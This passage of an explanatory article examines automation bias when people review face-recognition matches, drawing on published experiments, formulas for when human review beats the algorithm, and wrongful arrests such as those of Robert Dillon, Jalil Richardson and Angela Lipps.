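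All the men in the task with scores were White and all those in the task with life stories were Black, while 69% of the participants were White. People usually find it harder to judge faces from another racial group, and they rely more on outside information when a comparison is hard. The results therefore don't show that life stories sway people more than numbers do.

Researchers found contextual bias in fingerprint examination well before face searches became common. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* describes a covert test in which five experts re-examined prints they had matched in their own past cases, this time with different case information. Most changed their conclusions. In a later study that Stewart and Kukucka cite, examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a confirmed alibi. People sometimes change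 their minds on a second look anyway, so bias may not account for the whole 17%. In an experiment described in *A Biased Opinion*, invented DNA results influenced people more when the fingerprints were harder to compare. Misleading results lowered accuracy among people who were otherwise doing well, and correct results raised it among those who were struggling.

Background information can therefore make a reviewer right more often and still cause harm, because a detective may count the same information twice. Suppose a candidate's record of similar robberies makes him three times as likely to be the robber. If the record influences the reviewer's comparison and the detective then counts it again, the case against the candidate may look nine times as strong instead of three. The detective cannot tell that the record affected the reviewer's conclusion, because the report describes a likeness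 between two faces.

### Why people follow the machine

Stewart and Kukucka base their account of automation bias on a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who drew mostly on studies of aviation and other control tasks. The review discusses several causes. People prefer the decision that takes the least mental effort, and they regard an automated aid as an authority with better powers of analysis than their own. They may also work less hard when they share a job with a machine, as people do in groups. Parasuraman and Manzey connect these tendencies to attention, because people check a machine less when they have other tasks to attend to. They found automation bias among experts as well as beginners.

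The fingerprint examiners spent less time on prints below first place, which is consistent with saving effort. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested the effect of time pressure directly in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. People gave an answer, saw the answer from a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The system's help improved accuracy most when people had seen the faces for only two seconds. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

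People who have seen two faces for only two seconds may rely more on the system because they know less about the faces and have more to gain from advice, not because they are lazy. The photographs had also disappeared before the system's answer came up, so nobody could look again. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, likewise found that labels swayed people more when masks covered part of the faces. In both cases, people reasonably relied more on the machine when their own evidence was poorer.

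Divided attention is harder to study with these experiments because participants saw one pair of faces at a time and had nothing else to do. Fysh and Bindemann cite European border guidance that allows one operator to watch up to seven passport gates at once. An officer watching a queue, a screen and several travellers may rely on a green light much more than a student in a quiet room does.

The evidence is mixed on whether people follow a machine because they see it as an authority. Pearson, Dror and colleagues, in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), suggest that people read certainty into a machine's output because it lacks the pauses and rephrasing that reveal doubt in a human speaker. Yet in the London experiment, people's general trust in AI was unrelated to how much they followed the algorithm. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm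 teams* reports that the more people trusted an accurate face-matching aid relative to their own judgment, the more they improved with its help. How much people trust a particular aid compared with themselves may matter more than their general trust in AI.

### Advice from machines and advice from people

Howard and colleagues told some volunteers that the labels they saw came from a computer and others that they came from a person, and the source made almost no difference to their judgments. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised the share of mismatches they accepted by 8.7 percentage points when they were told it came from a computer and by 8.3 points when they were told it came from a person. This suggests that they weren't following the computer because they thought it had special authority, since its labels would then have swayed them more than a person's. Similar shares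 of volunteers said they trusted computers (56%) and other people (53%) to identify someone, but more said they distrusted other people (18%) than computers (8%).

Pearson and colleagues asked 295 people to decide whether each of 80 faces was a real photograph or a synthetic image, and gave them guidance that supposedly came from AI or from humans. The guidance was right for half of the faces. People agreed with it on an average of 48.4 faces when it was attributed to AI and 46.9 when it was attributed to humans, a difference that could easily be chance. The result supports Howard and colleagues' finding, although spotting a synthetic face is a different task from comparing two faces.

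People agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. The researchers also conclude from this that people used the guidance strategically, but anyone with some skill at the task would show the same pattern without reading the guidance. In an earlier study without guidance, people were right about 67% of the time. At that rate, they would agree with right guidance on 26.8 faces and wrong guidance on 13.2 by judging the faces alone. The guidance therefore added about 3.5 agreements when it was right and 4.1 when it was wrong, which gives no sign that people could tell good guidance from bad.

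Pearson and colleagues found that, among people given AI guidance, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. They found no such effect among people given human guidance, and suggest that AI may be uniquely able to cause bias. This conclusion is tentative, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups really differing. The effect of trust also depends on the quality of the advice. Trusting guidance that is right half the time can only hurt, whereas trusting an accurate face-matching aid helped people in the study of trust in automation.

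In these experiments, automation bias looks like ordinary deference to advice, whether the advice comes from a machine or a person. A colleague's opinion could therefore be as influential as the machine's answer, which matters when a second reviewer knows what the first one decided. Deference to the machine may be different at work, where a reviewer sees the same machine succeed thousands of times and may never hear about its failures.

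### When following the machine is rational

A good reviewer who sees a machine's answer should usually take some notice of it. Let *R* be how many times as often the machine answers "same" for matching pairs as for mismatches. If its errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, the formula for the best criterion given earlier shows that a "same" answer should lower it by

$$\frac{\ln R}{d'}.$$

In Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, three quarters of the "same" and "different" labels were right, so *R* was 3. For students with a d′ of about 1.1, the best criterion was about 1.0 lower under a "same" label and 1.0 higher under a "different" one, a gap of 2. The actual gap was about 0.6 among students who checked every pair and 0.26 among those who ignored the labels. Wrong labels misled the students, but they would have made fewer mistakes overall if they had given the labels more weight. Howard and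 colleagues' labels were random, so *R* was 1 and the best gap was zero. The volunteers' gap of 0.22 was therefore too large, although they had no way of knowing that the labels were worthless.

A person who uses the machine sensibly can therefore still make more errors when it is wrong. A researcher can call these errors automation bias, in the sense defined earlier, only after showing that people gave the machine more weight than its accuracy justified.

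Real algorithms complicate the calculation because their errors are related to reviewers' errors. Both confuse people who look alike. When a reviewer already finds two faces similar, a match from the machine adds less evidence than its average accuracy suggests. The reviewer's doubt deserves more weight when it rests on a feature the software may not have used. Edakoth and colleagues give scars, marks and tattoos as examples of such features.

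How much a reviewer should trust the machine's answer also depends on the setting. Suppose a million travellers pass through passport gates, a thousand of them with someone else's passport, and the software wrongly accepts ten of those. An officer who overrules even 1% of the correct acceptances will stop about 10,000 genuine travellers and catch at most ten impostors, so it is reasonable to accept the gate's answer unless something looks wrong. But when police search a database for someone who probably has no record in it, a detective who trusts the top candidate as much as the officer trusts the gate will often be wrong.

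Reviewers should also defer less to the algorithm when the score is close to the threshold. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reports that its algorithm's errors clustered there, yet the system gave the same firm verdict as it did for any other score. A reviewer who sees only "match" cannot tell from that whether the pair barely passed or passed easily.

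Following the machine can mislead whoever relies on the review, even when it reduces the reviewer's own errors. If software is right 92.3% of the time for both matching and non-matching pairs of faces, a "same" answer multiplies the odds of a match by 12. If the reviewer always agrees with the software, the two answers together still multiply the odds by only 12. An investigator who treats the reviewer's agreement as an independent check would multiply them by 144 (12 × 12) instead. The investigator needs to know what the reviewer would have thought without seeing the machine's answer.

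## Whether a person and a machine together beat the machine alone

A reviewer who sometimes disagrees with the machine will correct some of its errors and overturn some of its correct answers. The two together beat the machine alone only if the corrections outnumber the new errors. If the reviewer always agrees with the machine, the results are the same as they would be without review.

### How many correct answers a reviewer can afford to overturn

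Suppose a system compares 10,000 pairs of faces and judges 97.6% of them correctly, so it makes 240 errors. A reviewer who fixes 40% of the errors adds 96 correct answers. But if the reviewer also overturns 1% of the system's 9,760 correct answers, that adds about 98 errors, slightly more than the reviewer fixed.

If the system is right on a share *a* of pairs, and the reviewer fixes a share *k* of its errors and overturns a share *o* of its correct answers, review raises accuracy when

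$$(1-a)\,k > a\,o.$$

This condition is harder to satisfy when the system is more accurate. The last column below shows how many correct answers a reviewer can overturn before doing more harm than good, assuming the reviewer fixes 40% of the errors.

| Accuracy of the system | Errors in 10,000 pairs | Errors fixed | Correct answers the reviewer can afford to overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 800 | 10% |
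| 90% | 1,000 | 400 | 4.4% |
| 97.6% | 240 | 96 | 0.98% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 4 | 0.04% |

Reviewers who improved an agency's results with its old software may make them worse after the agency buys better software.

### When a less accurate review is still worth having

Accuracy gives false matches and false rejections equal weight, though they are rarely equally bad. Suppose half of the same 10,000 pairs show one person and half show two, and the 240 errors are 120 false matches and 120 false rejections. The agency has a reviewer check only the 5,000 pairs that the system called a match. The reviewer rejects 40% of the false matches (48) and 2% of the true ones (98).

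The review raises total errors from 240 to 290, so accuracy falls from 97.6% to 97.1%. It cuts false matches from 120 to 72 but raises false rejections from 120 to 218. The review is therefore worth having if a false match is more than about twice as bad as a false rejection. Many people would accept that trade when a false match can put an innocent person in a cell and a false rejection loses the police one lead. When the software checks benefit claimants, a false rejection may be the worse mistake, and then it makes more sense to review the rejections.

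Review isn't always worthwhile, though, even when one kind of error is worse than the other. In the test by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers caught 79% of the hardest false matches but also rejected a third of the true matches. If reviewers with the same error rates checked 10,000 travellers whom a gate had accepted, ten of them impostors, they would stop about eight impostors and some 3,300 genuine travellers. Review would then be worthwhile only if letting in an impostor were over 400 times as bad as delaying a genuine traveller.

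### Five experiments with an accurate machine

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) provides the fullest evidence on whether reviewers meet the break-even condition. It reports five experiments, with predictions and analyses registered in advance. People recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with the computer's answer on the screen. Half the pairs in each set were matches. In every experiment, a control group judged both sets without help, and its accuracy hardly changed from the first set to the second.

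The researchers based the computer's answers on a real algorithm, which got all 168 pairs right. To give people something to correct, they showed the wrong answer for the pairs closest to the algorithm's threshold. In the fifth experiment, they instead showed one group wrong answers only for pairs people find easy, which earlier volunteers had judged correctly 89% to 99% of the time. Another group saw wrong answers for the pairs people find hardest.

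| Experiment and machine | Person alone | Person with machine | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: verdict only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| 1b: verdict and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| 2a: accuracy disclosed, good machine | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% |
| 2a: accuracy disclosed, poor machine | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% |
| 2b: accuracy not disclosed, good machine | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% |
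| 2b: accuracy not disclosed, poor machine | 76.0% | 75.0% | 54.8% |
| 3: errors on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| 3: errors on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% |

In these results, people working with a machine did better than people alone but worse than the machine alone. An agency whose staff now check faces unaided would gain seven to ten percentage points by giving them a good machine, but one that already has the machine would lose seven to 14 points by letting people like these overrule it.

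People using the machine scored lower than the machine alone mainly because they trusted it too little. In experiment 1a the machine was right on 82 of the 84 pairs, and people were right on about 70 after seeing its answers. If they corrected both of its errors, they must also have overturned about 14 of its correct answers, and overturning more than two would have put them below the machine's score. The researchers had told them that the machine was right 97.6% of the time.

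They also trusted the machine too much when it was wrong. When it labelled photos of two different people as a match, accuracy on that pair was 15 percentage points lower than among people who judged it without help. When it labelled two photos of the same person as different people, accuracy was 5 points lower. Each figure comes from only two pairs of faces, but later experiments found the same tendency. Because people followed some wrong answers and rejected many right ones, simply telling reviewers to trust the machine more, or less, would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

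The experiment with easy errors gave people their best chance of beating the machine. Most people could spot the machine's eight errors, and a reviewer who corrected them all would still match the machine after overturning eight of its 76 correct answers. Carragher and Hancock had predicted that this group would beat its machine, but it fell short by about six pairs. If its members corrected all eight errors, they must have overturned about 14 correct answers on average. Accuracy on the easy pairs also fell when the machine's answer was wrong, so people did not reliably catch even these errors. The result is less certain than the others because this was the smallest group, with 38 people, and the gap was much narrower when measured by d′ (2.27 against 2.62).

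People who were told only that the inaccurate machine would be right on "most" pairs were about as accurate with it as without it, so they seem to have noticed that its advice was bad. But people can lose that ability when the faces are harder to compare.

### Trust, hurry and hard faces

In a later experiment, reported in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 160 people judged 40 pairs of faces on their own and 40 with a simulated system that was right on 38. Their accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3% with the system, still below the 95% it achieved alone. On average, they corrected 1.1 of its two errors but overturned about 2.6 of its 38 correct answers.

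Before seeing the system's answers, 130 of the participants said they trusted it to help and 30 said they didn't. Those who trusted it improved more, by a median of 10 points compared with 6.25. But on average they got 1.06 of the two wrongly labelled pairs right, compared with 1.33 among those who didn't trust it. The two groups had done equally well on such pairs without help. An agency that hires or trains for trust in the software may therefore make fewer mistakes overall but catch fewer of the software's errors, and catching those errors is usually the reason for having a reviewer. The finding about wrongly labelled pairs needs repeating, because each person saw only two of them and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

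Most participants expected to be less accurate with the system's help than the system was alone. They knew it was 95% accurate, but on average they predicted they would be right 81.5% of the time, and only 12 of the 160 expected to beat it.

In the experiment on time pressure by Hua and colleagues, people who had two seconds to look at the faces were right on about 63% of their first answers and 77.6% of their final answers, which they gave with the machine's help. With ten seconds, accuracy rose from about 68% on first answers to 79.8% on final ones. The help made up for most of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, but they still did much worse than the machine alone, which was right 92.3% of the time.

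People switched from their first answer about half the time when the system correctly contradicted them and about 40% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them (both figures are estimates from the published counts), so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. Wrong labels lowered people's accuracy at every viewing time. The drop looked larger in the two faster conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each condition had only two wrongly labelled pairs.

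The difficulty of the faces also affects whether people notice that a machine is often wrong. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) gave people 30 pairs of faces from either a normal or a hard set. Participants answered, saw a suggestion with a similarity score, and could then change their answer. The researchers altered the scores to create machines that were right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time.

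| Machine's accuracy | Normal pairs, before and after advice | Hard pairs, before and after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

People largely ignored the machine that was nearly always wrong when they judged normal pairs, but they followed it on hard pairs, where their accuracy fell by 16 points. People who can't judge the faces themselves can't check the machine's advice. In a survey afterwards, those who had judged normal pairs rated the more accurate machines as more useful, while those who had judged hard pairs saw little difference between the machines.

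Nobody would knowingly buy a system that is wrong 19 times out of 20, so the 16-point fall is an extreme case. The good machine is closer to practice, and people who used it scored 15 points below it on normal pairs and 30 points below on hard ones. However, each group had only 20 people and their scores varied widely, so small differences in the table mean little. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also found that people's accuracy fell by four points when a machine that started well became worse without notice, and by one point when they saw a message that the machine had changed, but these differences are also too small to mean much.

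### Combining answers given separately

In all these experiments, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's answer. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) instead combined ratings that people and algorithms had given separately to 20 difficult pairs of faces. People rated each pair from −3 (confident that the faces belong to different people) to +3 (confident that they belong to the same person). Combining one forensic examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings.

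The method is a weighted average. If *h* is the person's rating and *m* is the machine's score, converted to the same scale, the joint rating is

$$w\,h + (1-w)\,m,$$

where *w* is the weight given to the person. To convert the machine's scores, the researchers match its lowest score to the lowest human rating and its highest to the highest, and space the rest evenly between them. A simple average sets *w* to one half. Suppose a reviewer gives a pair +1, a weak "same", and the machine's converted score is −2.5. The average is −0.75, so the joint answer is "different". If the reviewer gives +3 and the machine −1, the average is +1 and the reviewer prevails. Whoever is surer carries more weight, and nobody has to decide whether to overrule anybody. Plain yes-or-no answers would not allow this, because a disagreement would be a tie.

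Averaging works because the errors partly cancel. A reviewer may misjudge one pair because of a haircut, and the software may misjudge another because of a shadow. If both judges' ratings are equally noisy and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the sensitivity of the simple average is

$$d'_{\text{joint}} = \frac{d'_h + d'_m}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}.$$

If two judges each have a d′ of 2, averaging their judgements gives a d′ of 2.83 when their errors are unrelated, 2.31 when the correlation is 0.5, and only 2 when they always make the same errors. A reviewer who has already seen the machine's answer tends to move towards it, which raises the correlation. The average then gives the machine's opinion more weight than the reviewer's own.

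Human and algorithm judgements remain somewhat correlated even when the reviewer can't see the algorithm's result. In Carragher and Hancock's data, the real algorithm tended to give less clear-cut scores to the pairs that people found hard. The correlation was 0.56 for matching pairs but only 0.27 in absolute value for mismatches, so a person's independent judgement may add more when checking whether the software has wrongly matched two different people.

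The formula also explains why a weaker judge can help a stronger one. If the person's and the machine's errors are unrelated, averaging their ratings beats the machine alone as long as the person's d′ is more than about 41% of the machine's. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, looked for this limit in two sets of existing data. In the first, the machine scored 94.7% (the chance of rating a true match above a pair of strangers), and adding the ratings of people who scored as low as 85.5% could improve the result. In the second, which reused the 2018 ratings, the machine scored 95.8% and the limit was 77%. Converted to d′, these limits are about 65% and 43% of the machine's sensitivity, so the simple model is a little optimistic.

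Averaging the machine's ratings with anyone's, regardless of skill, is riskier. In the first data set, combining the machine with each of the 73 participants gave a mean score of 96.2%, better than the machine alone, but 18 of the combinations did worse than the machine, and the lowest scored 87.4%. In the second set, which included students and fingerprint examiners with no training in faces, the mean was 94.4%, slightly below the machine's own score. When the researchers averaged only the people within the limit and otherwise kept the machine's answer, the means rose to 96.9% and 97.5%. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the limit and measured the gain on the same ratings. An agency would have to test its staff and then check whether the rule still worked on new faces.

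The age of the software matters more. The machine in the first data set used a network described in 2015. The algorithm that Carragher and Hancock started from made no errors on the full version of the same test, so averaging its judgments with people's could not have improved its results on those pictures. As software gets better, fewer people come close enough to its accuracy to help on clear photographs.

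Averaging separate ratings still looks much safer than letting people overrule the machine. Carragher and Hancock's first group had an unaided d′ of 1.67, which was 42% of the machine's 3.96. By the formula, averaging their ratings with the machine's would have given about the same accuracy as the machine alone if their errors were unrelated to the machine's, and somewhat lower accuracy if they were related. Overruling the machine lowered accuracy by 14 points. Carragher and Hancock suggest trying averages in practice, with some way for the operator to flag an outrageous error. With averaging alone, a reviewer who notices a tattoo that rules the candidate out can only give a strong "different" rating, which a high score from the machine may cancel.

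### The people who beat the machine

Some people did well with the system's help, although the group averages don't show it. In the trust experiment, 74 of the 160 participants matched or beat the system's 95% accuracy when they had its help. Half of those 74 scored exactly 95%, eight of them by accepting every answer the system gave and another eight by correcting both its errors but overturning two of its correct answers. The other 37 beat the system, and 15 of them got every pair right.

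With only 40 pairs, some of this must be luck. If all 160 participants had been equally skilled, with the average rates of correcting and overturning, about 18 would have beaten the system by chance and about three would have had perfect scores. The real numbers are well above that, so some people seem to be better at working with a machine. Those who equalled or beat the system had been more accurate without help (85.7% against 79.2%). But a single short test would be a poor way to pick them, because the three participants who had perfect scores before they saw the system's answers scored 92.5%, 95% and 97.5% with its help.

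Beating the machine doesn't prove that the person and the machine worked well together. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* tested 94 people with a real algorithm that was right on about 93% of pairs. Without its answers, 30 people were more accurate than the algorithm. With its answers, the number was again 30 when people were told that it was 95% accurate, 31 when they were told 70%, and 40 when they were told nothing about its accuracy. The group's average accuracy stayed below the algorithm's in every case.

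### What the volunteers lacked

None of these experiments in which people could overrule the machine tested forensic examiners, the reviewers most likely to succeed. In one test by Towler and colleagues, super-recognisers judged 97% of difficult pairs correctly, examiners 90% and students 82%. Reviewers also need to know when to trust their own judgment, and the volunteers were poor at this. In the trust experiment, their confidence in their ability was almost unrelated to their accuracy. In the time-pressure experiment, even the first answers that people called "definite" were right only 74% of the time, so certainty was a poor reason to overrule a system that was right 92.3% of the time. By contrast, *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that both examiners and super-recognisers had some insight into their own accuracy.

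The volunteers also had little reason to take their time. Carragher and Hancock paid theirs £2.50, and their sessions averaged 18 minutes, or about six seconds a pair. An examiner may spend many minutes on one comparison and has to answer for the result. This defence doesn't cover the many people who check faces for a living without an examiner's training or time. White and colleagues found that the passport officers they tested were no more accurate than students.

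Software also makes some mistakes that almost anyone would notice, such as matching people of different sexes. The experiments provide little evidence about these. Carragher and Hancock included pairs such as Barack Obama and Donald Trump, but only to check that participants were paying attention, and the machine gave no answer for them. A reviewer who overruled the system only when it seemed obviously wrong would overturn hardly any correct answers and could meet the break-even condition even with excellent software.

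Most of the test photographs were clear and taken from the front, and the photographs in some pairs were taken only minutes apart. Police and border systems process worse pictures, on which software makes more errors, leaving more for a reviewer to correct. But people also do worse on poor pictures, and those tested by Merino and colleagues were already guessing at a resolution where the software still did well. Review is more valuable for a poor picture only if the reviewer sees or knows something that the software missed.

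The best argument for keeping a person involved may be that an investigator can use evidence other than the faces. The volunteers had only two faces to compare, but an investigator can find out that a candidate was in prison on the day of the robbery, or was at work 300 miles away. Such evidence can expose a false match between two people who look almost identical, because its errors don't depend on how alike they look. It also seldom wrongly rules out the real offender. An investigator who uses it can correct the machine without being better at comparing faces, provided that somebody looks for the evidence before making an arrest.

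## How a wrong match passes through investigators and witnesses

In the known wrongful arrests, several people usually had a chance to catch the wrong match before anyone was jailed. An operator picked the candidate, a detective looked at the photographs, a witness chose the candidate from a line-up, and a prosecutor and a judge read the file. Any of them could have stopped the error, but most were judging the same thing, whether one face looks like another, and most knew that someone else had already decided the faces matched.

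### Several checks of one likeness

Suppose four people check each candidate in turn, and each wrongly accepts a fifth of the strangers. That is close to the 21% of hard false matches that volunteers accepted in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues. If the four people's errors are unrelated, the chance that all of them accept the same stranger is

$$0.2^4 = 0.0016,$$

or 1 in 625. Now suppose instead that one stranger in five looks so much like the wanted person that everybody accepts him, and that nobody accepts the other four. Each checker still errs on a fifth of the strangers, but a fifth of the strangers now pass all four checks. An agency that tested its staff one at a time would get the same scores in both situations, so good individual scores don't prove that a chain of checks is safe.

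Real checks fall somewhere between these extremes. Writing $A_i$ for "checker *i* accepts this stranger", the chance that he passes three checks is

$$P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\,P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2).$$

The later terms measure how often a person accepts a stranger whom everyone before them has accepted. Such a stranger is unusually similar to the wanted person, so these rates are higher even if people don't discuss the match. Knowing the earlier answers raises them further. In the label experiment by Howard and colleagues, an answer that supposedly came from another person swayed volunteers about as much as one from a computer.

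### Verifying a fingerprint from Madrid

The best-documented failure of this kind involved fingerprints. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people, and Spanish police found a print on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its database with an image of the print and got a list of 20 candidates. An examiner matched the print to the fourth, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and he spent two weeks in custody. A court-appointed expert also said the print was Mayfield's, on the same day that Spanish police attributed it to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

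The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006 and found several causes. Mayfield's print was unusually similar to the one on the bag, as the closest wrong print in a database of tens of millions is likely to be. Once the examiners had found up to ten points of similarity, they expected the smudged print to share other features of Mayfield's clean print, and began to see ones that were not there. They also explained away differences that should have ruled him out.

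The second examiner knew what the first had concluded. Robert Stacey wrote in a 2004 report for the FBI that the first examiner was a respected supervisor and that colleagues were not expected to disagree with him. The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's conclusion, but they did not work for that supervisor, and in April they reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI took more than a month to accept that they were right.

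### A line-up built around a lookalike

Detectives often take a face match to a witness, hoping for evidence that does not depend on the software. Robert Dillon, the Florida man whom a search linked to an attempted child luring 300 miles from his home, is suing the police with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) explains why a witness may not provide such independent evidence.

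A photo line-up places the suspect's picture among pictures of "fillers", people known to be innocent. Police choose fillers who look like the suspect so that he doesn't stand out. When software has picked an innocent man as the suspect, he resembles the culprit because the software searched for similar faces. The fillers are chosen to match him rather than the culprit, so they usually resemble the culprit less than he does. A witness who looks for the picture closest to the face they remember will tend to choose the innocent man.

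The cosine scores described earlier make this easy to see. If the candidate scores 0.7 against the culprit and a filler scores 0.7 against the candidate, and their remaining differences are unrelated, the filler's expected score against the culprit is only

$$0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49.$$

How much a witness's choice is worth depends on how often the witness would choose the suspect if he were guilty and how often if he were innocent:

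$$\text{weight of a choice} = \frac{P(\text{witness picks him} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{witness picks him} \mid \text{innocent})}.$$

In an invented example, a witness shown six photographs picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. When police have found an innocent suspect through, say, a mistaken tip about a car, the witness picks someone 48% of the time and picks the suspect in a sixth of those cases, or 8% of the time. Being picked therefore multiplies the odds that a suspect is guilty by 60/8, or 7.5. If software found the innocent suspect because he looks like the culprit, the witness might pick him 40% of the time, and being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A detective who treats both line-ups as equally good evidence overrates the one that followed the face search by a factor of five.

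The complaint goes further and calls the witness's choice a mere repetition of the match, which is too strong as a general rule. Software compares a candidate with a camera still, while a witness may remember a scar, a voice or a way of standing that the still did not capture. A witness with a good memory can therefore reject a lookalike. The complaint cites no experiment that measures how often witnesses do so, but it says that in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs after a search had put that person's photograph in the set.

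In other cases an officer, rather than a witness, confirmed the match by eye. The complaint cites the cases of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland. Parks spent ten days in jail although he could prove he had been miles from the crime scene. An officer who compares one photograph with one suspect has no fillers to choose by mistake, so the procedure cannot expose a weak memory.

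### Two warrants in Jacksonville

The complaint describes Dillon's case almost day by day, from his side. His lawyers present some claims as beliefs they have yet to confirm, including that no colleague reviewed the search. The earlier steps, from the phone photos of a screen to the 93% score, gave the investigators a poor lead. The table lists the people who could still have stopped it.

| Date | Who could have stopped the error | What they knew or could have asked | What happened |
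|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2023 | Sheriff's sergeant who ran the search | The picture was poor, and the list may have held other candidates | He reported a "93% match on facial features" |
| 15 December 2023 | Lead investigator | On the phone, Dillon said he had never been to the town and described a scar from his hairline to his nose | The investigator left the call out of the file |
| 10 January 2024 | Officer who showed the line-up | The restaurant's manager had been busy during the incident, while the girl had spoken to the man | The manager picked Dillon, and nobody showed the girl any photographs |
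| 12 January 2024 | Lead investigator | Number plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county over three days | The investigator did not follow this up |
| 31 July to 1 August 2024 | Prosecutor and judge | The warrant application gave the score and the manager's choice, but not the plate search or where Dillon lived | The judge signed the warrant |

The manager wrote that she was "100%" sure of her identification, which depended on her knowing the suspect as a regular customer. But Dillon lives 300 miles from the McDonald's, so he was very unlikely to be a regular there. Either the suspect was a regular and almost certainly not Dillon, or the manager was mistaken about knowing him and had little basis for recognising anybody. Her statement should have weakened the case, but the warrant application left out the word "regular" and presented her choice as agreement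 with the face search.

According to the complaint, the plate search indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county, but it showed only that no reader had recorded them. If readers catch, say, 70% of visiting cars over three days, finding nothing cuts the odds of guilt to about a third. He could also have come by some other means. Still, the result was evidence in his favor that did not depend on what his face looked like. The investigator had also searched the town police's records and found no earlier contact with Dillon.

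The investigator made no entries in the case record between January and the end of July, so urgency doesn't explain the missing checks. A deputy arrested Dillon at home in August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to raise bail.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had run that search for the smaller neighbouring police department, later made a similar mistake in a case of its own. In April 2025 a man bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park and then learned it was stolen. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* describes how investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville.

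Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up that investigators showed to the witness and the witness's brother. Even if both men picked Richardson, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than two independent identifications, because both saw the same lookalike among the same fillers. Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Florida before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, house and custody of two of his children.

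Biometric Update, citing a Charlotte television station, gives a different account of the search, in which a deputy compared the footage with a fake Georgia identity card that the seller had used. If software wrongly matched the seller's face to Richardson's, a better comparison might have caught the mistake. But if the card carried Richardson's stolen picture, the comparison might have been right, and the investigators would have needed to ask how his face got onto the card. The man whose Facebook photographs a sex offender copied had the same problem. In either version, somebody could have telephoned Richardson's employer before asking for a warrant.

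The sheriff's office replied that detectives use every available resource and that it would be wrong to assume that face recognition had decided the matter. Sheriff T. K. Waters had earlier said that if a detective offered him a face match as grounds for arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office". Both statements can be sincere, because a detective who also has a line-up has more than a match in the file, even though the line-up was held only because of the match.

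### When a name travels between police forces

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, became a suspect in a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, more than 1,200 miles from her home. A woman there had withdrawn thousands of dollars with a fake military ID. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar case and ran fake IDs from that case through face recognition software they had bought, as Ratanpal (2026) reported from a press conference by Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski. The software returned what West Fargo's chief called a "potential suspect with similar features", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

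West Fargo's officers passed the name to Fargo, whose detectives did not know where it came from. They wrongly assumed that West Fargo had sent surveillance pictures to the state's face recognition system, as Zibolski explained in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). He also said his department would not have allowed the software that West Fargo used. A detective could have discovered the mistake by phoning West Fargo to ask which picture it had searched and with what software.

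Instead, a Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media pictures and driving licence photo. This might have caught a poor match, but the software had chosen Lipps because she looked like another woman, so checking more pictures of her face mostly tested the same likeness again. Her bank records provided separate evidence of where she had been on the days of the fraud.

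The bank records that placed her in Tennessee during the frauds took a long time to reach anyone who would act on them. *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that US marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025, that she then spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, and that no investigator interviewed her properly until 19 December. Prosecutors dismissed the charges within days.

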